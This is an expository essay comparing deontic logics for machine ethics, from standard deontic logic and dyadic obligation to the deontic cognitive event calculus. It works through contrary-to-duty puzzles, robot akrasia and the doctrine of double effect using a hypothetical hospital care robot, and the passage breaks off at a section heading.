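# Comparing deontic logics for machine ethics by expressive power and modal operators

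## Deontic logic and what makes one logic more expressive than another

Deontic logic studies obligation, permission and prohibition. Its name comes from a Greek word for what is binding or proper. Hilpinen and McNamara (2012), in *Deontic Logic*, trace its questions back to the Middle Ages, although it became a field of symbolic logic only in the 1950s, with the work of the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. For most of its history, philosophers used it to study the structure of moral and legal reasoning. More recently, some computer scientists have wanted to use it to control machines.

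Machine ethics is the field that tries to build moral constraints into artificial agents. A logic used for this purpose must let designers state norms and let a program prove from those norms that an action is permitted. *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that a robot should perform only those actions that it can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes a similar arrangement, in which a planner proposes an action and a separate ethical reasoner checks it against explicit moral and legal theories before the machine carries it out, then returns a verdict with an explanation. The check does not consider how the planner chose the action, so its reliability depends on how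 the norms are expressed. The reasoner cannot check a norm that the language has no way to state, and if a designer states a norm badly, the reasoner will return a wrong verdict even though its proof is valid.

### Obligation as truth in ideal worlds

Logicians usually start from a single operator, O, and read Op as "it is obligatory that p". They then define Pp ("p is permitted") as ¬O¬p and Fp ("p is forbidden") as O¬p. Fourteenth-century philosophers already used these equivalences, and Leibniz explained the obligatory as what is necessary for a good person to do and the permitted as what is possible for a good person to do. Unlike necessity, however, obligation does not imply truth, since people often leave their obligations unfulfilled.

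Possible-worlds semantics makes the analogy exact. A possible world is a complete way things might be. For each world, a model specifies which worlds are acceptable relative to it, meaning those in which everything obligatory in the original world comes about. Op is true at a world if p holds in all the worlds acceptable relative to it, Pp if p holds in at least one of them, and Fp if p holds in none. The only condition is that every world has at least one acceptable world.

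The logic of these models is standard deontic logic (SDL), which modal logicians also know as KD. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets it out as classical propositional logic with two axioms and a rule:

- Axiom K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its antecedent is obligatory, so is its consequent.
- Axiom D: Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
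- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, Op is a theorem.

D holds because of the condition on models. If p and ¬p were both obligatory, both would hold in some acceptable world, and no world contains a contradiction. Necessitation makes every logical truth a duty, which looks odd. Few logicians defend the rule on its merits. They keep it because it places SDL in a well-studied family of modal logics. Together with K, it yields what Hilpinen and McNamara call a consequence rule, by which anything that an obligatory thing logically entails is also obligatory. A parallel rule holds for permission, and the fourteenth-century philosopher Roger Roseth had a counterexample to it. I am permitted to repent of my sin, and repenting of it entails being in sin, but it hardly follows that I am permitted to be in sin.

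Many duties hold only on a condition, and logicians express these with a two-place operator called dyadic obligation, where O(p/q) reads "p is obligatory given q". Its semantics ranks worlds from better to worse instead of dividing them into acceptable and unacceptable. O(p/q) is true when p holds in all the best q-worlds, meaning the worlds where q is true and that no other q-world outranks. The plain Op becomes O(p/⊤), where ⊤ is any logical truth, so an unconditional duty depends on the best worlds overall. Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent (2024), in *Dyadic Obligations*, study the weakest logic of this kind, Lennart Åqvist's system E, which places no condition on the ranking. Other systems add conditions. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) notes that authors differ over "best", which may mean that nothing ranks higher or that the world ranks at least as high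 as every rival. Many also adopt a "limit assumption", that there are always best worlds of the relevant kind. Without it, q-worlds might keep improving forever, and O(p/q) and O(¬p/q) would then both be true because there would be no best q-world to serve as a counterexample to either.

### Extensional and intensional contexts

Suppose the man in flat 4 is the new headteacher of the local school, but his neighbour Ruth does not know this. If "The man in flat 4 has a beard" is true, it stays true when we replace "the man in flat 4" with "the new headteacher". "Ruth believes that the man in flat 4 is a plumber" may become false under the same replacement. The first context is extensional, which means that exchanging terms for the same thing, or sentences with the same truth value, never changes the truth of the whole. "Ruth believes that" is an intensional operator because such an exchange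 can change the truth of the whole.

"Ought" is also intensional. If a man has paid his rent and scratched Ruth's car, the sentences reporting these acts are both true, but he ought to have done the first and ought not to have done the second. An operator that depended only on the truth value of the sentence after it could not distinguish the two. Possible-worlds semantics can, because it also uses the sentence's truth value in other worlds.

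In SDL, one can always replace a sentence after O with a logically equivalent one. This seems not to hold for belief, since a person can believe a simple truth of arithmetic and doubt a long-winded equivalent of it. Contexts that do not allow this replacement are called hyperintensional. Much of the dispute over machine ethics is about how many such operators a robot needs. The deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), a logic from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, has relatively many, with operators for belief, knowledge, intention and obligation. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* describes its uses as "highly intensional reasoning processes" and gives the example of the false-belief task, in which a child has to predict where a person will look for an object that someone else moved while that person was away.

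### From propositional to higher-order logic

Propositional logic treats whole sentences as units and joins them with "not", "and" and "if". It represents "The nurse has approved the dose" as a single letter, so it cannot refer separately to the nurse or the dose. Standard deontic logic (SDL) adds the operator O, read as "it is obligatory that", to this language.

First-order logic represents the structure within a sentence using names, predicates and relations, and it can quantify over individuals with "for all" and "there is". A designer can write that every patient has a nurse, or that no drug in the cabinet is safer than this one. Its contexts are extensional, meaning that replacing a name with another name for the same thing never changes whether a sentence is true.

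Quantified modal logic combines operators such as O with quantifiers, and their order affects what a sentence means. "For every patient in pain, it ought to be that she gets relief" is about the patients actually on the ward. "It ought to be that every patient in pain gets relief" is about ideal worlds. If nobody is in pain in those worlds, the second sentence is true even if nobody has a duty to treat a patient who is actually in pain.

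Higher-order logic (HOL) adds quantification over properties and functions, so it can express that two drugs share every property that matters for safety. Other logics can also be defined inside HOL, because a proposition can be treated as a property of worlds. Benzmüller and colleagues define the possibility operator this way, so that "possibly p" is true at a world when p is true at some world accessible from it.

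### Two senses of "more expressive"

"More expressive" has two senses, and one of these languages can be more expressive than the one before it in one sense but not in the other.

In the definability sense, one logic is at least as expressive as another if every formula of the second has an equivalent in the first, meaning a formula true in exactly the same models. A proof can settle whether this holds. In the other sense, a logic is more expressive if a person can write down more ordinary claims about duty, belief and action more or less as they stand, without encoding them. This is for someone who has to formalise rules, such as a hospital's, to judge, and the answer is partly a matter of taste.

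Two logics can express the same obligations even if one is harder to read. Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently found that deontic logic can do without a primitive obligation operator O. They started with a modal logic in which □ means "necessarily", added a constant d for "all normative demands are met", and defined Op as □(d → p). The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the theorems of standard deontic logic (SDL) match their translations exactly. But d seems to contain the idea of obligation that the definition was meant to replace, and an engineer reading □(d → p) has to work back to the "ought". Translating modal formulas into first-order formulas that quantify over worlds also preserves their truth conditions, but the result no longer looks much like a rule for nurses.

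Modal power is a narrower notion that covers which operators a logic has and whether they nest, meaning that one can occur within the scope of another. SDL has one operator, which nests with itself. For example, O(Op → p), "it ought to be that obligations are met", is a well-formed formula, although not a theorem. Adding an operator for "Jane brings it about that" makes it possible to draw distinctions that SDL cannot. Jane may have a duty not to light a candle, or a stronger duty to see to it that the candle stays unlit, which could mean locking it in a box so that no one else can light it.

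Adding operators to a logic does not automatically make it better, because each new operator interacts with the existing rules. For example, adding a knowledge operator to SDL in the obvious way produces the paradox of epistemic obligation. Suppose that a robot ought to know that a patient has had the wrong drug. Whatever is known is true, so by SDL's consequence rule, the patient ought to have had the wrong drug.

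### Five sentences about a care robot

The following case is a construction for the purpose of comparing logics, and no published study uses it. A care robot, unit 7, works nights on a hospital ward under a human supervisor. Five statements are true of it:

- **S1.** The robot ought not to give the drug without the supervisor's approval, and if it does, it ought to report this.
- **S2.** The robot believes that it ought to obey the supervisor, who is the night nurse, which it does not know.
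- **S3.** The robot knows that it itself gave the drug, not merely that unit 7 did.
- **S4.** Every patient in pain ought to get the least harmful drug available.
- **S5.** The approval rule gives way in an emergency.

S2 puts an obligation inside a belief, which extensional logics cannot represent correctly. If the supervisor is also the night nurse, these logics let one description replace the other, and so attribute to the robot a belief about the night nurse that it does not hold. S3 describes a de se attitude, one that an agent has about itself as itself. A robot that did not know it was unit 7 could read in the log that unit 7 gave the drug and not realise that it had anything to report. S4 needs quantifiers over patients and drugs, and a comparison between drugs. SDL has none of these features, so it can represent each of these statements only as an unanalysed letter, with or without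 O in front. S1 and S5 look easier because they seem to need only "ought", "not" and "if".

### S1 in standard deontic logic

S1 combines a primary norm with a contrary-to-duty obligation, which is an obligation that applies when the agent has violated another one. In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that SDL cannot faithfully express such a pair together with two further everyday sentences. In his example, a man named Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go.

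The ward case follows the same pattern. Let g stand for "the robot gives the drug without approval" and r for "the robot reports an unapproved dose".

1. The robot ought not to give the drug without approval.
2. It ought to be that if the robot does not give the drug without approval, it does not report an unapproved dose.
3. If the robot does give the drug without approval, it ought to report an unapproved dose.
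4. The robot gives the drug without approval.

These sentences describe a possible night, and none of them follows from the other three. A good formalisation should preserve both facts. Sentences 1 and 4 become O¬g and g. Each conditional can be written in two ways in SDL, with O applied either to the whole conditional or only to its consequent, which gives four combinations.

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
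|---|---|---|
| O(¬g → ¬r) | g → Or | Inconsistent |
| O(¬g → ¬r) | O(g → r) | Sentence 3 follows from 1 |
| ¬g → O¬r | g → Or | Sentence 2 follows from 4 |
| ¬g → O¬r | O(g → r) | Sentence 3 follows from 1, and 2 from 4 |

The top row is closest to the English. From O¬g and O(¬g → ¬r), axiom K gives O¬r. From g and g → Or, modus ponens gives Or. So the robot both ought to report and ought not to report, which contradicts axiom D.

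Moving O to the front of sentence 3 removes the contradiction but makes the norm redundant. The conditional g → r is true whenever g is false, so the consequence rule derives O(g → r) from O¬g. In the same way, it derives O(g → ¬r), and also that it ought to be the case that if the robot gives an unapproved dose, it gives a second one. O¬r still follows from the first two sentences, so a robot that consulted this theory after giving an unapproved dose would find a proof that filing the incident report is forbidden.

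With O on both consequents, sentence 2 becomes ¬g → O¬r, which is true given g, whatever comes after the arrow. The set is consistent, and the robot can derive Or. But it also derives O(¬g ∧ r), meaning that it ought both to refrain from giving the unapproved dose and to report giving one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* discusses this "pragmatic oddity" using a broken promise, where one ought both to keep the promise and to apologise for not keeping it. On the ward the result is arguably worse, since in every ideal world the robot reports a dose it did not give.

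The Internet Encyclopedia gives good reasons not to blame axiom D and drop it, although doing so might appeal, especially to people who think genuine moral dilemmas exist. Without D, both Or and O¬r still follow from the top row, even though nothing in the story suggests a dilemma. And in any logic that keeps K and necessitation, a single conflict of this sort makes everything obligatory, and therefore everything forbidden.

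The problem also arises without sentence 2, which S1 does not contain. S1 leads to a contradiction in SDL once we add the fact of the violation and the ordinary assumption that only a true report counts as a report. Under that assumption, reporting an unapproved dose entails having given one. The robot derives Or from g and g → Or, and the consequence rule then gives Og. This means the robot ought to have given the drug without approval, which contradicts the norm it started from. James Forrester published a puzzle with this structure in 1984, about a man who ought not to kill his mother but ought to kill her gently if he kills her at all.

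### What a ranking of worlds changes

Dyadic obligation gives the two conditionals the same form. The four sentences become O(¬g/⊤), O(¬r/¬g), O(r/g) and g. To see that they are consistent it is enough to describe four worlds, from best to worst:

- w1: no unapproved dose and no report
- w2: no unapproved dose, but a false report of one
- w3: an unapproved dose, which the robot reports
- w4: an unapproved dose, which the robot conceals

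The best world is w1, where the robot does not give the drug, so O(¬g/⊤) is true. It is also the best of the worlds without an unapproved dose, and it contains no report, so O(¬r/¬g) is true. The best world with an unapproved dose is w3, where the robot reports, so O(r/g) is true. If the actual world is w4, all four sentences are true together. They are also independent. Swapping w3 and w4 in the ranking makes only O(r/g) false, swapping w1 and w2 makes only O(¬r/¬g) false, and moving w3 to the top makes only O(¬g/⊤) false. If the original ranking is kept but w1 is the actual world, only g is false. Ciabattoni and colleagues treat Forrester's puzzle similarly, and their proof procedure constructs the model. When the procedure fails to derive a contradiction from the murderer's four premises, it yields a two-world model in which not killing ranks above killing gently.

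Swapping w3 and w4 in the ranking also shows that SDL cannot define O(r/g). SDL's operator depends only on the best worlds overall, and both rankings have w1 at the top, so every SDL formula has the same truth value at each world under either ranking. O(r/g) is true under one ranking and false under the other, so no SDL formula is equivalent to it. Since dyadic logic can express Op as O(p/⊤), it is strictly more expressive than SDL over ranked models. The two senses of expressivity agree in this case, because the claim that the designer could not write down faithfully is also one that SDL cannot define.

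Dyadic obligation also partly handles S5. O(¬g/⊤) does not entail O(¬g/e), where e is an emergency, since the best emergency worlds may be ones in which the robot acts without waiting. SDL cannot represent one duty overriding another because it does not allow duties to conflict, as the earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* points out. But with only a single ranking of worlds, O(¬g/⊤) remains true during the emergency, so the emergency dose still breaches the unconditional rule, just as a concealed dose on a quiet night does. Ciabattoni and colleagues claim only a "minimal account of exceptions" for system E and agree that a more adequate one needs a second ranking, of worlds by how normal they are. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) develops a semantics with both rankings. It compares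 the most normal worlds in which the agent complies against the most normal worlds in which it does not, and leaves out exceptional worlds.

The repair of S1 loses the step from a conditional duty to an actual one, since O(r/g) and g do not together yield Or. In the four-world model the robot has given the drug and O(r/g) is true, but the unconditional duty is still O¬r, because the best world of all contains no report. A program that used only unconditional obligations would again not report. Some logicians keep the inference and give up the dyadic operator, writing sentence 3 with an ordinary O on its consequent and an "if" stronger than the arrow of propositional logic. Forrester's case is awkward for this approach, because a man would then have a duty to kill his mother gently merely because he is going to kill her, even though he could still refrain. José Carmo and Andrew Jones instead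 derive two kinds of unconditional duty from the dyadic operator, an ideal one not to report and an actual one to report. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that "ought" does not seem to be ambiguous in this way, and that it is unclear which of the two duties should guide action.

Defenders of dyadic obligation often accept a restricted form of the inference, in which a conditional duty becomes unconditional once its condition is settled, meaning it can no longer be changed. This fits the ward example fairly well. While the robot is still holding the syringe, the unapproved dose is avoidable, and the robot's duty is to put the syringe down. Once the drug is in the patient's bloodstream, the dose is settled and the duty to report takes effect. But to apply this rule, the robot needs a record of what is settled at each moment, which a fixed ranking of worlds does not provide.

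## The view that robots need a highly expressive intensional logic

Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and their collaborators at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute want robots to reason about what agents know, believe, want and intend, and about what they ought to do. In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues let humans choose the deontic logic in which a robot must prove its actions permissible. Since then the group has argued for one family of logics, mostly the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) and its dialect DCEC*, in which an agent can refer to itself.

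A paper on weakness of will gives one of their clearest reasons. Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar G. and colleagues (2014), in *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, ask whether a robot could suffer from akrasia, the Greek word for acting against one's own judgement about what one ought to do. They do not think that robots can be persons or have human vices such as sloth. But they think that a poorly engineered robot could have a purely "intellectual" form of akrasia, and they worry about what this would mean in an autonomous weapon. Their definition, which Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, reproduce in lecture slides, has eight conditions. An agent's doing a forbidden action f is akratic if:

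1. The agent believes that it ought to do another action, o.
2. It desires to do f.
3. Doing f entails not doing o.
4. The agent knows this.
5. When it does f, its desire to do f overrides its belief that it ought to do o.
6. It does f.
7. It does f because of its desire.
8. At some later time, it believes that it ought to have done o.

On the ward, unit 7 might believe that it ought to wait for approval while a component built to relieve pain quickly gives it a desire to inject the drug at once. If the robot acts on that desire and later believes that it should have waited, it has been akratic. Only two of the conditions, that f rules out o and that the agent does f, don't refer to the agent's mental states. The others need operators for belief, desire or knowledge, and the belief that one ought to have acted differently places an obligation at one time inside a belief at a later time. SDL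 cannot express this. The authors admit that their account of "overriding" is purely mechanical and that they cannot capture the surge of emotion that usually comes with human akrasia.

### The three-ray diagram

The akrasia paper places DCEC* in a diagram with three rays, inspired by Leibniz's hope for a logic that could express all of human thought. DCEC* lies far along a ray of increasing expressivity. This ray starts with extensional logics, such as first-order logic and second-order logic (which can also quantify over properties), and continues to logics with intensional operators for knowledge, belief and obligation. The paper claims that DCEC* goes well beyond first- and second-order logic, and beyond belief-desire-intention (BDI) logics, a family of modal logics for modelling rational agents. It also claims that no other computational logic has DCEC*'s facilities for modalities and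 self-referential statements.

They name no dimension for the other two rays when they place DCEC*. An earlier version of the diagram, in the slides *What Does Watson 2.0 Tell us About the Philosophy, Theory, & Future* (Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar G., 2013), has labels but no definitions. Judging by the order of the labels, one ray runs from propositional logic through the logics of the semantic web to fragments of first-order logic, and another is for infinitary logics, which allow infinitely long formulas. The label "heterogeneous/visual" is harder to place. A Templeton Foundation grant summary lists three limits that Bringsjord's lab sees in the formal study of human knowledge: infinitary reasoning, the number of intensional operators, and the combination of symbolic with visual reasoning. These may match the rays, but the summary does not mention the diagram.

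The claim to go beyond second-order logic also depends on what "more expressive" means. Comparing what the logics can define requires models, and the group doesn't give DCEC's modal operators models of the usual kind. The claim makes more sense if it is about what a logic can state directly. A designer can write "the robot believes that it ought to wait" almost word for word in DCEC, which has separate operators for "believes" and "ought". Even in this sense, second-order logic has an advantage, because it can quantify over properties.

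### Sorts, events and operators

DCEC is a quantified modal logic in which every term has a sort, much as every variable in a typed programming language has a type. It has sorts for agents, moments, events, actions, action types and fluents. A fluent is a state that can hold at one time and not at another, such as a patient being in pain. "Giving the drug" is an action type, and action(u, give) is the event of unit 7 giving it.

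The core of the language is the event calculus, a first-order theory of how events change the world. The formula happens(e, t) means that event e occurs at time t, and Holds(f, t) means that fluent f holds at time t. Others express that an event initiates or terminates a fluent. If giving the drug at two o'clock initiates sedation and nothing terminates it, the theory implies that the patient is still sedated at three. The group's RAIR Lab at Rensselaer says that the event calculus has worked well for physical processes and stories but cannot handle belief because it is extensional. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate and Moe owned the knife, an agent that knew the knife's owner was the killer would also know that Moe was the killer, even without knowing that the knife was his.

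DCEC therefore adds operators to the first-order core. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* gives them in these forms:

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| P(a, t, φ) | At time t, agent a perceives that φ |
| K(a, t, φ) | At t, a knows that φ |
| B(a, t, φ) | At t, a believes that φ |
| D(a, t, Holds(f, t′)) | At t, a desires that state f hold at t′ |
| I(a, t, φ) | At t, a intends that φ |
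| S(a, b, t, φ) | At t, a tells b that φ |
| C(t, φ) | At t, it is common knowledge that φ |
| O(a, t, φ, χ) | At t, a ought to bring about χ if φ |

In most of these, φ can be any formula, including one that starts with another operator. The grammar limits the last argument of O to a statement that some action happens or does not happen. The akrasia paper similarly restricted intention, so agents could intend only actions. The 2017 version also lets them intend outcomes, which the doctrine of double effect requires.

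The ward robot's belief in S2 now has a fairly direct translation:

B(u, t, O(u\*, t, φ, happens(action(u\*, obey(s)), t′)))

Here u is unit 7, s is the supervisor, φ is the duty's condition, and u\* is DCEC*'s first-person term, which makes the belief de se. The supervisor is the night nurse, but a name for the night nurse cannot replace s, because s is inside a belief.

The group's work repeatedly sets four requirements for a moral machine's logic, and this formula meets three of them. The logic must have several modalities, because agents have beliefs about duties and form intentions that depend on those beliefs. It must index these modalities by time, because a robot may come under a duty at two o'clock and learn of it only at three. It must represent agents' de se attitudes, as in S3. Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, in *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, argue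 that we are morally competent partly because each of us knows what "I" ought to do. Fourth, it must have quantifiers that combine with the modal operators. S4 needs such quantifiers, and the doctrine of double effect requires quantifying over an action's effects and their numerical values.

### Inference rules instead of possible worlds

BDI logics explain belief and intention in terms of possible worlds, as SDL does for "ought". DCEC's designers reject possible worlds for these operators and use a proof-theoretic semantics, in which an operator gets its meaning from the rules for reasoning with it. For example, they explain "knows" by specifying when one may conclude that an agent knows something and what one may infer from that conclusion.

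Several of the rules are simple. An agent knows whatever it perceives. It believes whatever it knows, and whatever it knows is true. If one agent tells another that φ, the hearer believes that the speaker believes φ. So if two nurses give unit 7 conflicting accounts of a dose, the robot has to believe only that each nurse believes her own account, not that both accounts are true.

The rule that matters most for ethics leads from obligation to intention. It has three premises:

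- The agent believes that φ.
- The agent believes that it itself ought to do α if φ.
- The agent really ought to do α if φ.

In the 2014 version, the conclusion is that the agent knows that it intends to do α. Whatever it knows is true, so it does intend to do α. On the ward, φ could be "unit 7 has given an unapproved dose" and α the filing of a report. DCEC moves straight from the conditional duty to an intention, which avoids the gap that dyadic obligation left between a conditional duty and an actual one. The robot needs only to believe that the condition holds, so it will also intend to report an unapproved dose that it wrongly believes it gave, which seems a reasonable way for a robot to err.

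The double-effect paper also says that DCEC's dyadic O blocks the standard contradictions of deontic logic "and beyond", but it refers readers to a list of these puzzles without working through them. In DCEC, a designer usually has to write duties in as premises, and the calculus itself does not explain why they hold. In a logic that ranks worlds, by contrast, the ranking determines which conditional duties are true.

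Defining operators by rules makes them easy to add, since the authors accept any new construct that comes with suitable rules. But designers lose an independent check on those rules. The four worlds in the first section were enough to show that the ward norms are consistent, because no contradiction is true in any world. Without such models, a designer has to show in some other way that no series of inferences leads to a contradiction, and each new rule makes this harder.

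Under two further rules, an agent knows everything it can prove from what it knows, and believes everything it can prove from what it believes. The authors accept that people do not reason this perfectly and say that the rules suit more deliberate agents, such as organisations. Under these rules, an agent that knows one of two provably equivalent sentences also knows the other, and the same holds for belief. Knowledge and belief in this version of DCEC are therefore intensional, but not hyperintensional with respect to provably equivalent sentences.

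The same rules carry knowledge and belief forward in time without limit. This is harmless for knowledge, since facts in DCEC are dated, but it means an agent can never drop a belief. Suppose unit 7 believes at two o'clock that the supervisor approved the dose and learns at three that she did not. Under the rule as stated, it holds both beliefs. Because they contradict each other, it can prove anything from them, and so it believes everything.

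The most familiar kind of akrasia, in which someone correctly sees what she ought to do and does something else, also seems to be contradictory under these rules. In the 2014 version, an agent that intends an action perceives itself doing it. It knows what it perceives, and what it knows is true, so it does the action. Together with the rule from obligation to intention, this seems to imply that a robot will carry out any duty that is due at once, if it has the duty, believes that it does, and believes that the condition for it holds. One could read the rules as a description of a well-built robot and akrasia as a departure from them. This reading fits the paper's picture of a robot as a fixed core to which engineers add removable modules, each with its own knowledge base, since a badly designed module could cause such a departure.

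### The ethical stack

The group did not intend a robot to use its most expressive logic for every decision. The akrasia paper describes a stack of four reasoning layers that connects to DIARC, an existing control system for robots:

1. The bottom layer does fast, shallow processing. Its design borrows from the framework behind IBM's Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. It decides whether a situation needs deliberate ethical reasoning.
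2. The next layer reasons by analogy, looking for a past ethical decision in a similar situation.
3. If the analogy does not give a confident answer, the robot uses DCEC*, which is slower but more powerful.
4. The top layer is DCEC* with additions from conditional logic, the study of "if" sentences that the ordinary arrow of propositional logic does not capture.

The top layer is for sentences such as "If the robot had been more empathetic, Officer Smith would have thrived." If the robot was not more empathetic, the ordinary arrow makes both this sentence and "If the robot had been more empathetic, Officer Smith would have suffered" true, because their first half is false. A robot that learns from its mistakes must be able to tell the two apart. The authors think that even trolley problems, in which someone can save several people at the cost of one, need counterfactuals when analysed systematically.

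The stack saves computation, but the robot uses DCEC* only if the bottom layer, which is the least expressive, classifies a situation as ethically charged. An unapproved dose probably has obvious signs, such as a missing signature, but a dose approved for the wrong patient may look routine.

### The doctrine of double effect

The group's most detailed worked example is the doctrine of double effect, an old principle that permits some actions that cause harm as a side effect but forbids similar ones that use the harm to achieve the good. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* states the doctrine's conditions in words and gives a formal test for each. The tests use a background theory, which contains what the robot knows about the situation, and a function that gives each fluent (a fact that can change over time) a positive or negative value at each moment.

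| Condition | Formal test |
|---|---|
| The action is not forbidden | F1: the theory does not prove that the agent ought not to do it |
| The good outweighs the bad by enough | F2: the net value of the effects, summed up to a time horizon H, exceeds a threshold γ |
| The agent intends the good effects | F3a: the theory proves that it intends at least one of them |
| The agent does not intend the bad effects | F3b: the theory does not prove that it intends any of them |
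| The bad effects are not a means to the good ones | F4: the theory proves that no bad effect is a means to a good one |
| The agent would rather not have had to act | F5: left out |

F1 is weaker than the group's 2006 rule because it requires only that no prohibition be provable from the theory. If the designers forget to include a norm, F1 lets the robot go ahead where the 2006 rule would have stopped it.

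The means test needs an operator that neither the event calculus nor DCEC has. To find out whether a bad effect is a means to a later good one, the program removes from the theory every formula that mentions the people or objects involved in the bad effect. The bad effect was a means if the good effect then fails to occur, and only a side effect otherwise. For example, throwing a stone is a means to breaking a window because the window stays whole without the stone.

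Two of the printed formulas do not match these explanations. The formula for F1 has an extra negation, so an action passes if the theory cannot prove that it is *not* forbidden. As printed, the formula lets forbidden actions through and stops those that the theory proves permissible. The formula for the means test keeps the formulas it should remove. The authors' intended meaning is clear from the text, and their reported results fit it, but these errors show how easy it is to misstate a norm in a language this rich.

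The two trolley problems used to test the formalisation come from an experiment by Marc Hauser and colleagues in which subjects' judgements followed the doctrine. In both, a trolley is heading towards two people who cannot move out of the way. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to a second track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can push one person in front of the trolley, which will stop it and kill that person. Each death has a value of −1, everything else is valued at 0, and γ is 0.5.

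The robot's intention comes from the rule described above. The authors give the robot an obligation to save the two people, the belief that it has this obligation, and the knowledge that it is in the trolley situation. From these premises, the program derives that the robot intends that the two people not die. Ideally, the authors say, the robot would work out the obligation from more basic premises. They also write the obligation as a duty that certain deaths not occur, although the grammar restricts duties to actions.

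| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the theory | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Check of F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Verdict | Complies | Does not comply |

The group's theorem prover, ShadowProver, took another 0.57 seconds to check F1, F3a and F3b for both scenarios together. Only F4 distinguishes the scenarios. Switching still saves the other two people if the person on the second track is removed from the theory. But if the person the agent would push is removed, nothing stops the trolley and the two die. The program therefore counts the one person's death as a side effect of switching, but as a means of saving the two when the agent pushes.

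The result of the utility test, F2, depends on the choice of horizon. The trolley moves one position per unit of time, and the two people stand at positions 4 and 5, so without any action they die at times 4 and 5. The agent pushes a third person onto position 3, where that person dies at time 3. Summed moment by moment, the value of pushing is −1 up to time 4, 0 up to time 5 and 1 up to time 6, so pushing passes F2 only if the horizon is at least 6. The authors say that a longer horizon makes the doctrine stronger, but in this case it allows pushing to pass a test that it would fail with a shorter horizon.

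These results show that a program can apply a subtle moral principle to a small, complete description of a case in a few seconds. They are weaker evidence that the program needs a logic with operators for mental states. The tests for duty and intention gave the same answer for switching and pushing. The means test separated the two, and although the authors call "means" a modal operator, it doesn't depend on what anyone believes or intends. The authors also report that two earlier groups implemented versions of the doctrine in logic programs, but they object that those systems are extensional and so risk inconsistency when they deal with knowledge or intention, and that one of them is only propositional.

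Another of their examples makes a better case for an intention operator. Two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. They have the same options and the same utility function, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car complies with the doctrine. A record of the cars' actions and their outcomes cannot distinguish the two. One also cannot always infer an agent's intentions from its utilities. Most people would greatly value winning a million dollars, but few intend to win it, because they know how unlikely it is.

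### What the double-effect formalisation cannot do

The authors call their definition of a means a first attempt and say that it becomes unintuitive when both effects involve the same object. This could be a serious problem in a hospital. Suppose that a painkiller first slows a patient's breathing and then relieves her pain. Both effects involve the patient, so when the program removes every formula that mentions her, it also removes the grounds for her relief. It may then conclude that the slowed breathing was the means to the relief. Pain relief with a dangerous side effect is a standard example of what the doctrine is supposed to permit.

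They left out F5, the condition that the agent would rather not have had to act, because it requires counterfactual reasoning, which is hard to compute. They consider F5 an important part of the doctrine and not always implied by the other conditions. The stack's top layer was meant for this kind of reasoning, but the double-effect program does not use that layer.

The predicate that combines the tests to define compliance with the doctrine lies outside the language of DCEC. F1 to F4 use formulas of the calculus, but the overall verdict is a statement about what the theory proves. A designer could add a symbol for the predicate, though reasoning about it inside other operators would be difficult because its definition refers to provability. An engineer can therefore establish that unit 7's action complies, but the robot may have no way to know this. The authors want to write that one agent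 knows that another knows that a third agent's action complies, and they cannot yet do so. This is a significant gap in a logic whose main selling point is that it can express what agents know about right and wrong.

This version of DCEC also cannot quantify over formulas. Because it describes situations by formulas, a designer can ask whether a robot will comply at all times in a particular situation, but not whether it will comply in every situation. A hospital would arguably want the second question answered before it put the robot on a ward. The group's own example therefore needs a kind of quantification that higher-order logic, supposedly less expressive, already allows.

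To apply the doctrine to an existing machine, an engineer also needs access to the machine's prohibitions and intentions. The authors say that nobody can verify a complete black box in this way. One could ask it to state its intentions, but would then have to trust its answer. In what they describe as preliminary sketches, they show how a classical planning program could meet the requirement, with its explicit goal serving as its intention, and how one might extend a probabilistic decision model similarly. Their formalisation cannot handle uncertainty, and they expect efficiency problems as cases grow, because even first-order logic is undecidable.

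Some of the group's later work deals with agents that receive conflicting information, which DCEC's rules for belief handle badly. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, consider an "adjudicator" agent that has to solve an ethical problem using inconsistent reports from other agents. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (2024) argues that deductive logic alone cannot rationally settle which of several conflicting arguments to accept. On the ward, if one sensor indicates that the supervisor approved the dose and another indicates that she did not, unit 7 has to decide which to trust before it can apply the approval rule, and a more expressive deductive language would not resolve that conflict.

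## The view that first-order logic and logic programs are enough

Some researchers write norms for machines without operators for obligation, belief or intention. They use first-order logic, or programs made of if-then rules, and treat "forbidden" as a predicate like "heavy". Lokhorst (1996), in *Reasoning About Actions and Obligations in First-Order Logic*, works out the logic behind this approach and places it in an "anti-intensional" tradition. Von Wright began in this tradition, using deontic predicates in 1951, but he later gave them up because he could not see how they would express nested norms, such as a permission to permit something.

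### Obligation as a predicate of events

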